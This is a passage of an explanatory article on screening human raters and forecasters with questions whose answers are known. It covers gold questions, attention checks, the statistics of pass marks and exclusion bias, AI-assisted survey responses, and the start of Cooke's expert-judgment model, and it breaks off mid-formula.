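# Screening human raters and forecasters by questions with known answers

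## What it means to screen raters by answers known in advance

Screening by known answers is a way to control the quality of human judgments. Organisations that pay people to label data, compare the outputs of AI systems or forecast events often test them first, or mix test questions in with the real ones, and then drop anyone who fails or give their answers less weight. The test may be a question whose answer the organisation already has, or a rule that any reasonable set of answers should obey. Researchers and firms use such screens in crowdsourcing, forecasting tournaments, surveys of what people would pay for a public good, and chatbot training. The screens are meant to keep careless or incompetent answers out of the result, but a person can also fail because they disagree with whoever wrote the answers.

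Some raters are hired to read two chatbot answers to the same request and pick the better one. To check that they are reading, the company that commissioned the work can include, among the ordinary pairs, one in which one answer is sensible and the other is gibberish. Hardly anyone who reads both will prefer the gibberish, so a rater who picks it was probably not reading, and the company may throw out everything that rater has submitted. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) used a similar screen when collecting chatbot preferences in five countries. In the training round, 9.4% of the tasks were checks of this kind. For example, a prompt might request an essay for a high-school science project, and only one of the four responses would be an essay, while the others dealt with booking a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. A rater clicking at random would have a one-in-four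 chance of passing each check. The study removed anyone who failed two or more.

A rater is a person who labels, scores or compares items, and a forecaster is a rater who judges the probability of an event. The requester is whoever commissions the work. Target questions are the ones whose answers the requester wants but does not have. A control question, or gold question, is one that the requester mixes in with the target questions and whose answer the requester treats as known. A seed question is a control question for experts, drawn from their own field, whose true value they do not know when they answer. The answer key is the set of answers that the screen treats as correct. Some screens use a constraint instead of an answer key. A constraint is a rule that a set of answers must obey whatever the individual answers are. For example, the probabilities of rain and of no rain must add up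 to one. The pass mark is the score below which the requester excludes a rater. Exclusion drops all of a rater's answers, while weighting counts them for less in the average.

Much of the recent interest in these screens comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI model on people's ratings or comparisons of its outputs. In the usual procedure, described in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), raters compare pairs of responses, a separate "reward model" learns to predict which response people prefer, and developers tune the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A screen that changes whose comparisons count therefore changes what the reward model learns. Preference data often have no correct label, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out, so one way to check raters is to plant questions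 that do have known answers.

### Why a rater gives a "wrong" answer

A rater can fail a control question through carelessness, lack of skill or disagreement with the known answer, and the rater's response looks the same in each case.

Carelessness is the easiest rater problem to model. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, treat a rater as either reading the pair and choosing as a committed rater would, or picking one at random. A spammer, who answers without doing the task, always picks at random or always presses the same button. Such answers are noise, meaning variation that carries no information about the item or the rater's considered view.

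A rater who tries can still get answers wrong for lack of skill. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) tested for inattention and lack of skill separately. To catch inattention, they altered existing chatbot answers in simple ways so that the altered versions deserved low marks on a particular quality, and they removed raters who repeatedly failed these checks. To measure understanding, they had a separate, more expert team mark 210 of the same items and compared the ordinary raters' marks with the experts'. Average accuracy was 91%. A requester can train raters who do poorly on this comparison, but training would not help with spammers.

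Disagreement between raters is legitimate when they paid attention and understood the question but hold different views or readings of it. Whether this can happen depends on the task. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) places tasks on a scale. At one end are observable facts, such as how often the name "Susan" occurs in a document. In the middle are tasks that guidelines can define but where some items are ambiguous, such as an unclear photograph. At the other end are tasks that draw on a person's own beliefs, such as identifying sexist language. A rater who alone gives a different count of "Susan" has probably miscounted, while one who alone dissents about sexism may just hold a different view. Kraus and Kroll also had 86 people judge whether questions called for a subjective or value-based reply, and excluded six who failed a control question.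 Agreement among the remaining 80 was still only 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The check removed some inattentive people, but a great deal of disagreement remained, as Kraus and Kroll would expect for this kind of task.

Two complications blur the division. The first is that raters can attach different meanings to the same word. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each rater can be attentive and self-consistent, and Ghafouri and colleagues propose repairing the question. The second is that a rater may have no view to report. One rater in a public dataset scored the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Those scores are noise, but the rater may not have been lazy, because people asked for an opinion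 they do not have will often supply one. Ghafouri and colleagues add that such inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks.

### Six sources of a "known" answer

Answer keys differ in how certain their answers are. The list runs from the most certain source to the least certain, and the later sections follow the same order.

1. Plain fact or instruction. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising inside chatbot answers, raters comparing two versions had to identify the one that placed the advertisement earlier. Other checks simply tell the rater which option to select. There is nothing here for reasonable people to dispute, though a careful person can still slip.

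2. A resolved outcome. A forecaster gives a probability, the event happens or does not, and the world supplies the key. Seed questions also belong here, since the true value exists and the expert merely lacks it. The key is firm but one question settles little, because a forecaster who rightly says 80% will see the event fail to happen one time in five. A fair test of such a screen has to be out-of-sample, that is, measured on questions that the requester did not use to select or weight the forecasters.

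3. A law of probability. Someone who gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass and a 60% chance that it will not has made a mistake whatever happens to the bill. The incoherence score measures the distance between a forecaster's stated probabilities and the nearest set that obeys the laws. It exposes an error without locating it, since either of the two 60s could be the bad one.

4. Consistency of preference. The usual demand is that a rater who meets the same comparison twice should choose the same way. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons of chatbot responses after three days and favoured the same response in 68% of 75 cases. The figure was 74% where they had at first called one response much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Some of the wavering looks like near-indifference, which is no fault in a rater.

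5. The requester's opinion. The research team answers some items itself and expects raters to match. In a case described in *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), researchers labelled two tweets in advance as inoffensive or highly offensive, choosing ones on which they expected no disagreement. The key is then as good as that expectation.

6. The majority's opinion. Here the other raters are the key. To recruit for *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019), the researchers chose 600 crowd workers whose answers in past tasks had agreed well with other people's. No one has to write an answer key, and anyone in a minority, for whatever reason, scores badly.

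Requesters often mix these sources in one rule. The tweet study put five checks into each batch of 40 questions: one instruction, two repeated items and the two tweets labelled in advance. The researchers dropped every batch with two or more failures, so they treated a rater who missed the instruction and a repeated item the same as one who disagreed with the team about both tweets. The difference is easier to see in a study of German TikTok comments, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026). The researchers excluded one rater who failed one of three instruction checks and so fell below the 80% pass mark. They excluded another who passed the checks but agreed with the other raters at barely above chance (0.13 on a similar scale) about whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively. The evidence against the first rater is thin, since one mistake in three checks was enough to fail. The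 second rater differed from the others on a question of judgment, which could reflect error or opinion.

### What an exclusion does to the average

One piece of arithmetic governs every exclusion, whatever the source of the key. Give each rater a number for the answer to the target question, say 1 for view B and 0 for view A. Give each a second number, *pass*, equal to 1 if the screen keeps the rater and 0 if it does not. Multiplying the two wipes out the answers of everyone who failed, so

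mean among those who pass = E[answer × pass] / P(pass),

where E is the average over all raters and P(pass) is the share who pass. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

Cov(answer, pass) = E[answer × pass] − E[answer] × P(pass).

Divide the second line by P(pass). The first term on the right becomes the mean among those who pass, and the second becomes the mean of all raters. Hence

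**mean among those who pass − mean of all = Cov(answer, pass) / P(pass).**

Filtering raters doesn't change the average answer only if passing the filter is uncorrelated with the target answer. The same equation applies to weighting if each rater's weight replaces *pass* and the average weight replaces P(pass).

*Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018) states the identity for surveys that reach only part of a population. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) gives a version due to Meng (2018), which writes the shift as the product of three terms: the correlation between inclusion and answer, the square root of the ratio of people left out to people included, and the spread of the answers. For a fixed share of exclusions, hiring more raters does not shrink the shift. A survey researcher cannot calculate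 the correlation from the sample alone, because it lacks the answers of the people left out, but a requester who filters after collection can, because they also have the answers of the raters who failed.

Suppose 1,000 raters choose between views A and B. Of these, 200 are careless and split 50/50. The other 800 are attentive, and 30% of them hold view B. The raw share for B is 34% (340 out of 1,000), 4 points above the true 30%. Careless raters pass either of two screens 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing on one question with four options. The even screen passes 95% of attentive raters. The uneven screen passes 95% of the attentive raters who hold A but only 60% of those who hold B, perhaps because its answer key favors A.

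| | No screen | Even screen | Uneven screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless raters kept | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Attentive holders of A kept | 560 | 532 | 532 |
| Attentive holders of B kept | 240 | 228 | 144 |
| All raters kept | 1,000 | 810 | 726 |
| Share for B | 34.0% | 31.2% | 23.3% |

The even screen brings the result closer to the truth, but the uneven one leaves it 6.7 points too low, a larger error than with no screen. The uneven screen lowers B's share by 10.7 points. The covariance shows that 2.6 of those points come from losing careless raters and 8.1 from losing attentive people who hold B. Some unevenness is tolerable, since with the other numbers fixed, the screen does more harm than good only if fewer than about 71% of attentive B-holders pass.

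Both screens lower B's share, however, and a requester who saw only that drop could not tell whether the screen had corrected the result or distorted it, since removing a real bias also changes the average. To tell which has happened, the requester needs evidence about why people failed, which methods for auditing a filter try to provide.

Screening out raters can change the results greatly or hardly at all. Ghafouri and colleagues examined a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. The more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests. They take this as a sign that inconsistent answers lean towards permissiveness. It could also be partly an artefact of the scale, because a rater who scores nearly everything close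 to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a consistency screen will tend to favour severe raters. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) dropped people who gave the same answer throughout, and its main estimate, of how far disagreement among people rises with disagreement among language models, went from 0.339 to 0.343. This suggests that this exclusion mattered little, but automatic checks had already turned away other respondents, and the comparison doesn't show how their removal affected the estimate.

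### How common such filtering is

The broadest count comes from *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 language research papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers report some filtering after collection for 669 of the tasks, or 25%. The rate fell from 28.1% in 2018–2021 to 23.9% in 2022–2025. A likely reason is that filtering is mostly done in crowd work, and the share of tasks done by crowd workers fell from 47% to 25% between the two periods. Legitimate disagreement is most likely on social topics such as hate speech and bias, and 72% of crowd-annotated studies on those topics report filtering, compared with 62.5% of other crowd-annotated studies.

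These figures are rough. The category includes removing faulty items as well as raters, the sample includes only papers that mention human annotation in the title or abstract, and some papers may have filtered without reporting it. The human coders who built the survey's reference set agreed poorly on this category (0.19, where 0 is chance), which suggests that papers describe their filtering vaguely. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a narrower survey of hate-speech datasets, found similarly vague reporting. About half of the datasets (69) had no clear account of any quality assurance, and 12 used tests of the raters.

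Where studies do give numbers, the losses vary widely. Hidden test questions typically removed 5–10% of raters from each part of the argument-quality project. The tweet study lost 12% of its data, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* lost 151 of 972 judgments, some because they were incomplete. In *RoFT* (2020), a study of whether people can spot machine-written text, about a quarter of 200 crowd workers failed a check that told them which option to select. Removing them cut the data from 3,244 annotations to 1,848.

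## Control questions and attention checks

Plain facts and direct instructions provide the most reliable answer keys. The requester writes items of these kinds, mixes them in with the target questions, then drops or retrains raters who score below the pass mark. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the items and the pass mark.

### Writing and planting the questions

Almost any item can serve as a control question on a task like counting words, but tasks that call for judgment need more carefully chosen ones. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018) describes a useful kind, the partly subjective question, which has several correct answers and at least one incorrect one. Suppose raters must say whether a photograph shows someone in fashionable clothes. If it shows a clothed person, "fashionable" and "unfashionable" are both defensible,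 but "there is nobody in the picture" is wrong. A requester who counts only the wrong answer as a failure can check that raters looked at the picture without testing their taste. The gibberish chatbot answer works the same way.

Raters can also easily spot items this clear. Vuurens, de Vries and Eickhoff (2011), in *How Much Spam Can You Take?*, analysed 850 judgments of how well web pages matched search queries, made by 33 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. About 9% of the workers seemed to click carelessly most of the time but answer some questions properly, perhaps the easy ones that they took for tests. Their answers matched the majority's 52% of the time, compared with 75% for good workers and 20% for workers who clicked at random throughout. Such workers could pass a handful of easy control questions.

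In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues recommend making control questions resemble the rest of the task, including its awkward cases, but careful people disagree about those cases. In their own experiment, workers drew boxes around faces in photographs, and the researchers left out cartoon characters and statues to avoid disputes over what counts as a human face. A requester who wants an undisputed answer key will usually end up with control questions that are a little easier than the real ones. If the requester reuses the same few questions, workers also come to recognise them, and browser plug-ins may let workers warn one another.

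The requester also has to decide when to ask the control questions. An entry quiz consists only of control questions, and raters must reach a certain accuracy before they can start. Nobody has to redo any work when a rater fails, but the quiz only shows how people perform when they know they are taking a test. Hidden control questions, scattered through the job, can catch someone who passes the quiz and then stops trying. They cost more because a platform that removes a rater midway typically discards all of that rater's answers, and as Jin and colleagues point out, other raters then have to answer those questions again. A visible control question looks like any other until the rater answers it, and then the screen shows the correct answer.

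Respondents who fail a check need not be excluded. In *Does Stigmatized Social Risk Lead to Denialism?*, a survey experiment about diabetes and HIV, about 7% of respondents could not identify what they had just read, and the researchers showed them the text again.

### What the pass mark does

Suppose a requester plants 10 control questions with two options each and asks for at least 8 right answers. If a rater matches the key with probability p on each question, independently of the others, the chance of passing is the sum of the chances of getting exactly 8, 9 and 10 right:

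P(pass) = 45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

The 45 is the number of ways to choose which two questions the rater misses, and the 10 is the number of ways to miss one.

Suppose a screen has ten two-option questions and raters pass if they match the key on at least eight. A careful rater who matches the key 90% of the time passes with probability 0.19 + 0.39 + 0.35 = 0.93, so 7% of careful raters fail by chance. Someone who flips a coin passes with probability 56/1,024, or 0.055. An attentive rater who reads the guidelines differently from whoever wrote the key, and so matches it 75% of the time, passes with probability 0.53. The screen therefore keeps out nearly all the coin-flippers, but also almost half of the attentive raters who read the guidelines differently.

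Changing the pass mark trades one error for another:

| Right answers needed, out of 10 | Careful rater (matches 90%) | Attentive rater with a different reading (75%) | Coin-flipper (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.055 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.001 |

Lowering the pass mark from 8 to 7 triples the share of coin-flippers who get in, but it cuts the failure rate among attentive raters who read the guidelines differently from 47% to 22%. Raising it to 9 instead excludes most of the coin-flippers who pass at 8, but also a quarter of the careful raters. The best pass mark depends on the mix of raters. If 60 of 100 raters are careful, 20 read the guidelines differently and 20 flip coins, a pass mark of 8 excludes about 33 people. About 19 of them are coin-flippers, and the other 14 or so (42% of those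 excluded) were paying attention.

A longer test does not solve this problem. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 16, the careful rater's chance of passing rises to 0.96 and the coin-flipper's falls to 0.006, but the chance for the rater with a different reading also falls, to 0.41. As questions are added, each rater's score gets closer to their true rate of agreement with the key, so anyone whose true rate is below 80% will almost certainly fail a long enough test. The requester has to lower the pass mark to keep these raters, or drop the questions that the two readings answer differently.

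Offering more options per question helps. With four options, a guesser is right a quarter of the time and has only a 2% chance of getting at least 6 out of 10. The requester can then set the passing score at 6 and still keep 92% of the raters who match the answer key 75% of the time.

The formula assumes that a rater's misses fall at random, but in two important cases they don't. The first is a spammer who always presses A. If A is the correct answer to half of the 10 control questions, the spammer scores exactly 5 and always fails, but if A is correct for 8 of them, the spammer always passes. The requester should therefore make each answer correct equally often. The second case is a group of raters who match the key on every type of item except one, on which they consistently take another view. If two of the 10 control questions are of that type, they all score 8 and pass. If three are,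 they all score 7 and fail, so one more question of that type can remove a whole point of view from the data. This is a stronger version of an objection by Vuurens and colleagues, that control questions don't allow for differences of opinion.

When control questions are answered on a scale, the requester also has to decide how extreme an answer must be to pass. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) used two control items from a standard questionnaire about morality. One asks how relevant it is to right and wrong whether somebody was good at maths, and the other asks whether it is better to do good than to do bad. On a six-point scale, 92.2% of an already screened human sample answered in the lower half for the maths item and in the upper half for the other. Only 33% chose the lowest option for the maths item and the highest for the other. Most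 people who fail this stricter test are presumably paying attention but dislike choosing the ends of a scale.

### How many control questions to use

Every control question takes the place of a target question. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best balance for tasks in which raters estimate a number, such as a price. They model each answer as

answer = true value + rater's bias + noise,

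where the bias is the amount by which that rater habitually overshoots or undershoots, and the noise varies from question to question with variance σ². The requester averages a rater's errors on k control questions to estimate the bias, subtracts the estimate from the rater's answers to the target questions, and then averages the corrected answers of the r raters who answered each target question. This method corrects raters and excludes nobody.

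A corrected answer still contains two errors. One is its own noise, with variance σ². The other is the error in the estimated bias, which is an average of k separate noises and so has variance σ²/k. Averaging over r raters divides the total by r:

**expected squared error = (σ²/r)(1 + 1/k)**

If each rater answers ℓ questions and k of them are control questions, ℓ − k are left for target questions, and the number of raters per target question is proportional to ℓ − k. So the requester wants the k that minimizes (1 + 1/k)/(ℓ − k). Setting the derivative to zero gives k² + 2k − ℓ = 0, so k = √(ℓ + 1) − 1. As a rule of thumb, the number of control questions should be about the square root of the number of questions each rater answers.

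For 100 questions, the best number of control questions is 9, but anything from 5 to 15 raises the squared error by less than 4%. A single control question gives a squared error 65% higher than 9 does, and 50 give one 67% higher. If raters differ in how noisy they are as well as in their bias, the requester has more to learn about each of them, and the rule becomes roughly √(3ℓ), or between 15 and 17 control questions in 100.

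A requester can use fewer control questions by also comparing raters' answers to the target questions with one another. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler found that the best number per rater is then about ℓ/√n, where ℓ is the number of answers each rater gives and n is the number of target questions. With 50 answers per rater and 2,500 target questions, that is one control question. This reduction depends on modelling the raters correctly. When the researchers simulated biased raters but analysed them as unbiased, the best number of control questions rose to almost half of each rater's answers, and the combined method still did worse than scoring raters on control questions alone.

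Their price data show why raters should be checked against known answers. In that dataset, 155 students estimated the prices of 80 household items, and every student tended to guess too low. Comparing the students with one another could not have revealed this bias, but checking a few guesses against the real prices did. In a second dataset, 386 people predicted the points difference in 245 American football games. They showed no shared bias, though some were much noisier than others. The square-root rule fitted the football data well. For prices it gave too few control questions, but following it would have reduced accuracy only slightly.

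The correction makes sense for prices because a habit of guessing low is an error. But when raters score how offensive a comment is, one who always scores lower than the key may be less easily offended, and subtracting that "bias" would replace the rater's opinion with that of the person who wrote the key.

### Showing raters the right answers

The Amazon experiment on faces compared visible control questions with other standard ways to improve crowd work. Workers drew a box around every face in 140 photographs, each with 1 to 14 faces. Hettiachchi and colleagues scored each box by dividing its area of overlap with the correct box by the total area the two covered, and gave a missed face zero. Under ordinary pay, the average score was 73.7 out of 100, and it fell as the number of faces in a photograph rose.

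| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pay (baseline) | 73.7 |
| Pay set in advance by the number of faces | 69.1 |
| Bonus afterwards for each face boxed correctly | 59.5 |
| Photographs split into smaller jobs | 67.5 or 71.7, depending on who marked the faces first |
| Each worker adds to the last worker's boxes | 55.6 |
| Visible control questions, one photograph in five | 75.5 |
| Visible control questions, improved design | 79.3 |

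Visible control questions were the only standard practice that beat the baseline. After each one, workers saw the correct boxes drawn over their own, with a count of the faces they had missed. In this first version, researchers warned workers that they could lose future tasks if their accuracy was poor, but blocked no one. They kept all answers except those from three obvious spammers across the whole experiment, so the gain of 1.8 points did not come from excluding workers who failed. Learning may not explain the whole gain either, because many workers left after a few photographs, and Hettiachchi and colleagues think some did so because they had encountered the checks. The experiment had no group with hidden control questions, so it doesn't show whether visible or hidden ones work better.

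The timing of the tests made little difference to the overall result. Putting them all at the start also gave 75.5, although quality slipped as workers went on. A mixed schedule, with frequent tests early and one in 20 later, gave 75.7 and kept quality steady. It used 11 tests in a worker's first 100 photographs, compared with 20 on the regular schedule.

The larger jump, to 79.3, came when the researchers together added a running accuracy score on the screen, bonuses for reaching set levels, an extra test after each failure, and a block for workers who failed three in a row with a low average. They did not test these changes separately. In the first version, offering a bonus instead of the warning had made no detectable difference. The workers had also already qualified for box-drawing, so blocking probably could not help as much.

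Feedback of this kind suits tasks with right answers. For example, workers who learn where the edge of a face is will draw better boxes around faces. If the task were to judge which of two chatbot answers is more tactful, the same feedback would teach raters to reproduce the requester's idea of tact, and their rising scores would look like rising quality. Visible questions have an advantage over hidden ones for such judgments, because raters who can see the answer key can object to it.

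### Whether passing predicts good work

Control questions on facts are only useful for a judgment task if people who do well on the facts also do well on the judgments. *Knowing Your Annotator* (Barthet, Trivedi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with raters of emotion. Each rater watched a green screen for a minute and turned a mouse wheel to follow its brightness, then did the same for the pitch of a tone. The researchers controlled both signals, so they knew the right answer at every moment. They scored each wheel trace by how often it rose and fell with the signal, and called a rater unreliable if the average score was below zero. The raters then spent about half an hour using the wheel to mark how engaged the player seemed in 30 videos of shooting games.

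The short test predicted reliability on the videos for 16 of 20 raters, or 80%. Ten of the raters were experts (researchers and students at the University of Malta) and ten were crowd workers. All ten crowd workers were unreliable on both the test and the videos, which accounts for ten of the 16 correct predictions. Among the ten experts, the test was right about six. It wrongly flagged three who rated the videos reliably and missed one who fell just below the threshold for reliability. The test separated the two groups well but was not much use for choosing among experts.

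"Reliable" also had a different meaning in the second half. Nobody knows how engaged a player in a video really was, so Barthet and colleagues compared each rater with the median of the other four in the same group who watched the same clips. A crowd worker who scored badly might have been careless, or might have seen the games differently from four other people who also disagreed among themselves. The brightness and pitch tests do not have this ambiguity, because views on what makes a game exciting do not affect whether a tone is rising. A failure there points to inattention, slow hands or bad equipment. Equipment may well have played a part, since experts who did well on brightness also did well on pitch (a correlation of 0.89), but crowd workers, who used their own speakers or headphones, showed no such link.

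### What attention checks measure

An attention check is a control question that tests whether someone is reading at all. The most common form is an instruction, such as "select the third option", placed in a list of ordinary items. Researchers also use statements that are almost never true. *Transdiagnostic mental health symptom dimensions predict use of flexible model-based inference* (2026) used both, including a claim to have sailed around the world alone, and excluded anyone who failed even one instruction or more than one of the unlikely statements.

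In 2009, Oppenheimer and colleagues introduced a longer attention check, the instructional manipulation check. It hides an instruction in a block of text, telling the reader to ignore the question that follows and do something else, such as click on the title. *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* (2018) explains the reasoning. Online participants are often alone and in a hurry, and if an experiment depends on a small change in a question's wording, the change can only affect those who read the whole question. Oppenheimer and colleagues showed that including such a check can make a real effect easier to detect.

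People who fail attention checks tend to put in less effort elsewhere. In the diabetes and HIV survey, 13% of 1,946 respondents failed an instruction to select "not likely", and those who failed checks were more likely to do things like tick the same option all the way down a list. *Characterizing low effort responding among young African adults recruited via Facebook advertising* cites earlier work in which people who failed such items were more likely to speed through the survey.

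A single check is a poor measure of a person's attention. Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2014) gave American respondents four checks in the same survey. One asked for their favourite colour but told them to choose both red and green regardless of their preference. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) reports that the pass rates ranged from 69% to 81% and that the correlations between checks were only 0.41 to 0.47. The colour check and another about current feelings both had a pass rate of 81%, and the correlation between them was 0.44. It follows that if a researcher had excluded everyone who failed the colour check as inattentive, about 45% of those excluded would have been people who passed the check about feelings.

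Requiring a perfect score makes the opposite mistake, rejecting people who understood the material, more common. In another experiment that Nakamura and Imai re-examined, people read tips on spotting false news and then answered three questions about them. About 82% got any given question right, but only 66% got all three right. Allowing for slips and lucky guesses, Nakamura and Imai estimate that 84% had understood the tips. If so, more than a fifth of those people got at least one question wrong.

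These errors can change a study's result. The 2014 survey included an experiment in which people read an article about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally that stressed either public safety or free speech. The safety article lowered support for allowing the rally by 36 percentage points among all respondents, by 41 points among those who passed the check just before it, and by 40 among those who passed all four. Nakamura and Imai's estimate for attentive people is 48 points. With only 376 respondents, the margins of error overlap, so the gap may be partly due to chance. Their method also needs at least three checks and assumes that, among equally attentive people, failing one check is unrelated to failing another. That assumption is false if, for example, some people fail every check because they read English poorly.

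### Who fails, and what exclusion does to the sample

Some groups fail attention checks more often than others, so dropping everyone who fails leaves a narrower group than the study was meant to describe. Berinsky and colleagues found that passing was related to politically relevant characteristics of respondents. *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* (2025), which covers a much larger survey, reports that 4% of respondents failed the first of two checks and 24% of those who reached the second failed it. Failures were frequent in Brazil, India and Türkiye and much rarer in Romania, Uruguay and the United Kingdom. Younger people, men and people with less education were more likely to fail. The researchers take this last pattern as evidence that the checks worked, because other studies have found the same groups to be less attentive. They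 may be right, but the remaining sample is still older, more often female and better educated than the full set of respondents.

Reweighting the answers of those who passed can restore the balance of age, sex and education, but it accounts for the views of those who failed only if they would have answered like people of the same age, sex and education who passed.

In *Data Quality and Study Compliance Among College Students Across 2 Recruitment Sources* (2022), excluding students who failed attention checks would have done more harm than good. Of 407 students, 55 failed at least one check. Dropping them would have barely changed the consistency of answers within each psychological scale. On the worry scale, for instance, the usual measure of consistency (where 1 is perfect) would have risen from 0.931 to 0.935. Failure was unrelated to gender, age or year of study, but it was related to whether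 students identified as Black or as White, so dropping those who failed would have changed the racial make-up of the sample.

How far an exclusion moves an average depends on how many people fail and on how different they are. The covariance formula for exclusion can also take this form:

mean among those who pass − mean of all = share who fail × (mean among those who pass − mean among those who fail)

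If 60% of those who pass a check hold some view and 40% of those who fail do, dropping those who fail moves the result by 0.8 points when 4% fail and by 4.8 points when 24% fail. Low failure rates are one reason many studies report that their exclusions made no difference. *The Challenge of Debunking Health Misinformation in Dynamic Social Media Conversations* dropped 21 of 500 people for failing an attention or comprehension check, and putting them back did not materially change the results, as expected with so few exclusions.

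Berinsky and colleagues recommend using several attention checks and reporting results separately for each level of attention. Readers can then see whether the finding depends on the researcher's cutoff for counting someone as attentive.

### Answers written by AI

These checks assume that only a person who has read the question will answer it correctly. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) showed that AI can now answer online surveys coherently enough to pass standard attention checks. For two decades researchers treated careful, coherent answers as a sign of good data, but *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) concludes that they can no longer do so.

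How often this happens depends heavily on the platform and on whether one counts AI agents that work alone or people who consult a chatbot. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) surveyed 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and found agents in 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer everywhere else. The flagged responses looked more like the work of scripted bots than of language models. The survey company Prolific funded the study and built its detection tool. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check the result because Prolific has not released the tool.

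A later academic study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), found higher figures but a similar ranking. The share of respondents who failed at least one test for AI ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% among people whom the researchers watched in person. Some of those who failed will be people who looked up or pasted in an answer. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, suspected AI help with written answers in under 10% of cases on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, but they had no confirmed cases to check their suspicions against. Mechanical Turk stopped taking new customers at the end of July 2026.

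The most direct evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to 712,930 submissions. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of these. More than two-thirds of the workers had used it for a submission at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The count leaves out other chatbots, which most of these workers also used. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, the formats in which raters label data, and 55% involved a subjective response such as an attitude or a preference. Requesters approved and paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, almost exactly the same rate as for the other submissions.

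On present evidence, AI is a small problem on the better platforms and a serious one on Mechanical Turk. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood's work overstates the danger; one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Careless or dishonest humans may still be the larger problem. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Leib Litman describes an industry of people who fill out surveys for money, some of whom know hardly any English. Other researchers had mistaken these people's answers for those of bots.

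Control questions are poorly suited to catching raters who use AI, and a higher pass mark increases these raters' share of those who pass. Suppose that 95 of 100 raters are careful people who match the answer key 90% of the time, and the other five give every question to a model that always matches it. Raising the pass mark from 8 out of 10 to 10 out of 10 increases the AI users' share from 5% to 13%, because all five still pass while two-thirds of the careful people fail.

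Because a few workers account for most of the AI use, Sehgal and colleagues recommend judging people on their record across many studies. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, similarly propose recruiting widely for a preliminary study and inviting back only those who gave high-quality answers, which amounts to an entry quiz on a larger scale. Researchers who recruit this way should keep the preliminary answers of the people they don't invite back, since the main study will have no answers from them to compare with those of the participants.

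## Testing forecasters on questions whose outcomes are known

Someone can read every question carefully and still be wrong about how much they know. Attention checks cannot detect this, because their answers are obvious to anyone who reads them. Risk analysts test for it with seed questions, whose answers the experts do not know. Organisers of forecasting tournaments compare forecasts with what later happens.

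### Cooke's Classical Model

In 1988, the mathematician Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed the best-known way of using seed questions, the Classical Model, named by analogy with classical hypothesis testing. Public agencies and universities have used it where data are scarce, for example to judge the future of ice sheets, volcanic hazards on Montserrat and the chance that Asian carp will become established in Lake Erie.

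Each expert answers the seed questions and the target questions in the same form, usually by giving 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below the first number, an equal chance of falling above or below the second, and a 5% chance of exceeding the third. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about 90% of true values will lie between the 5% and 95% quantiles.

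The analyst then gives each expert two scores. The first, statistical accuracy, is a p-value. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain it roughly with an expert whose 90% ranges miss seven of ten true values. If each range had a 90% chance of containing the true value, seven or more misses would happen about nine times in a million, so the expert would score close to zero.

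The actual score uses all four intervals that the three quantiles create. An expert with good judgment should see 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of true values fall in them. If N is the number of seed questions and s₁ to s₄ are the shares that really fell in each interval, the analyst computes

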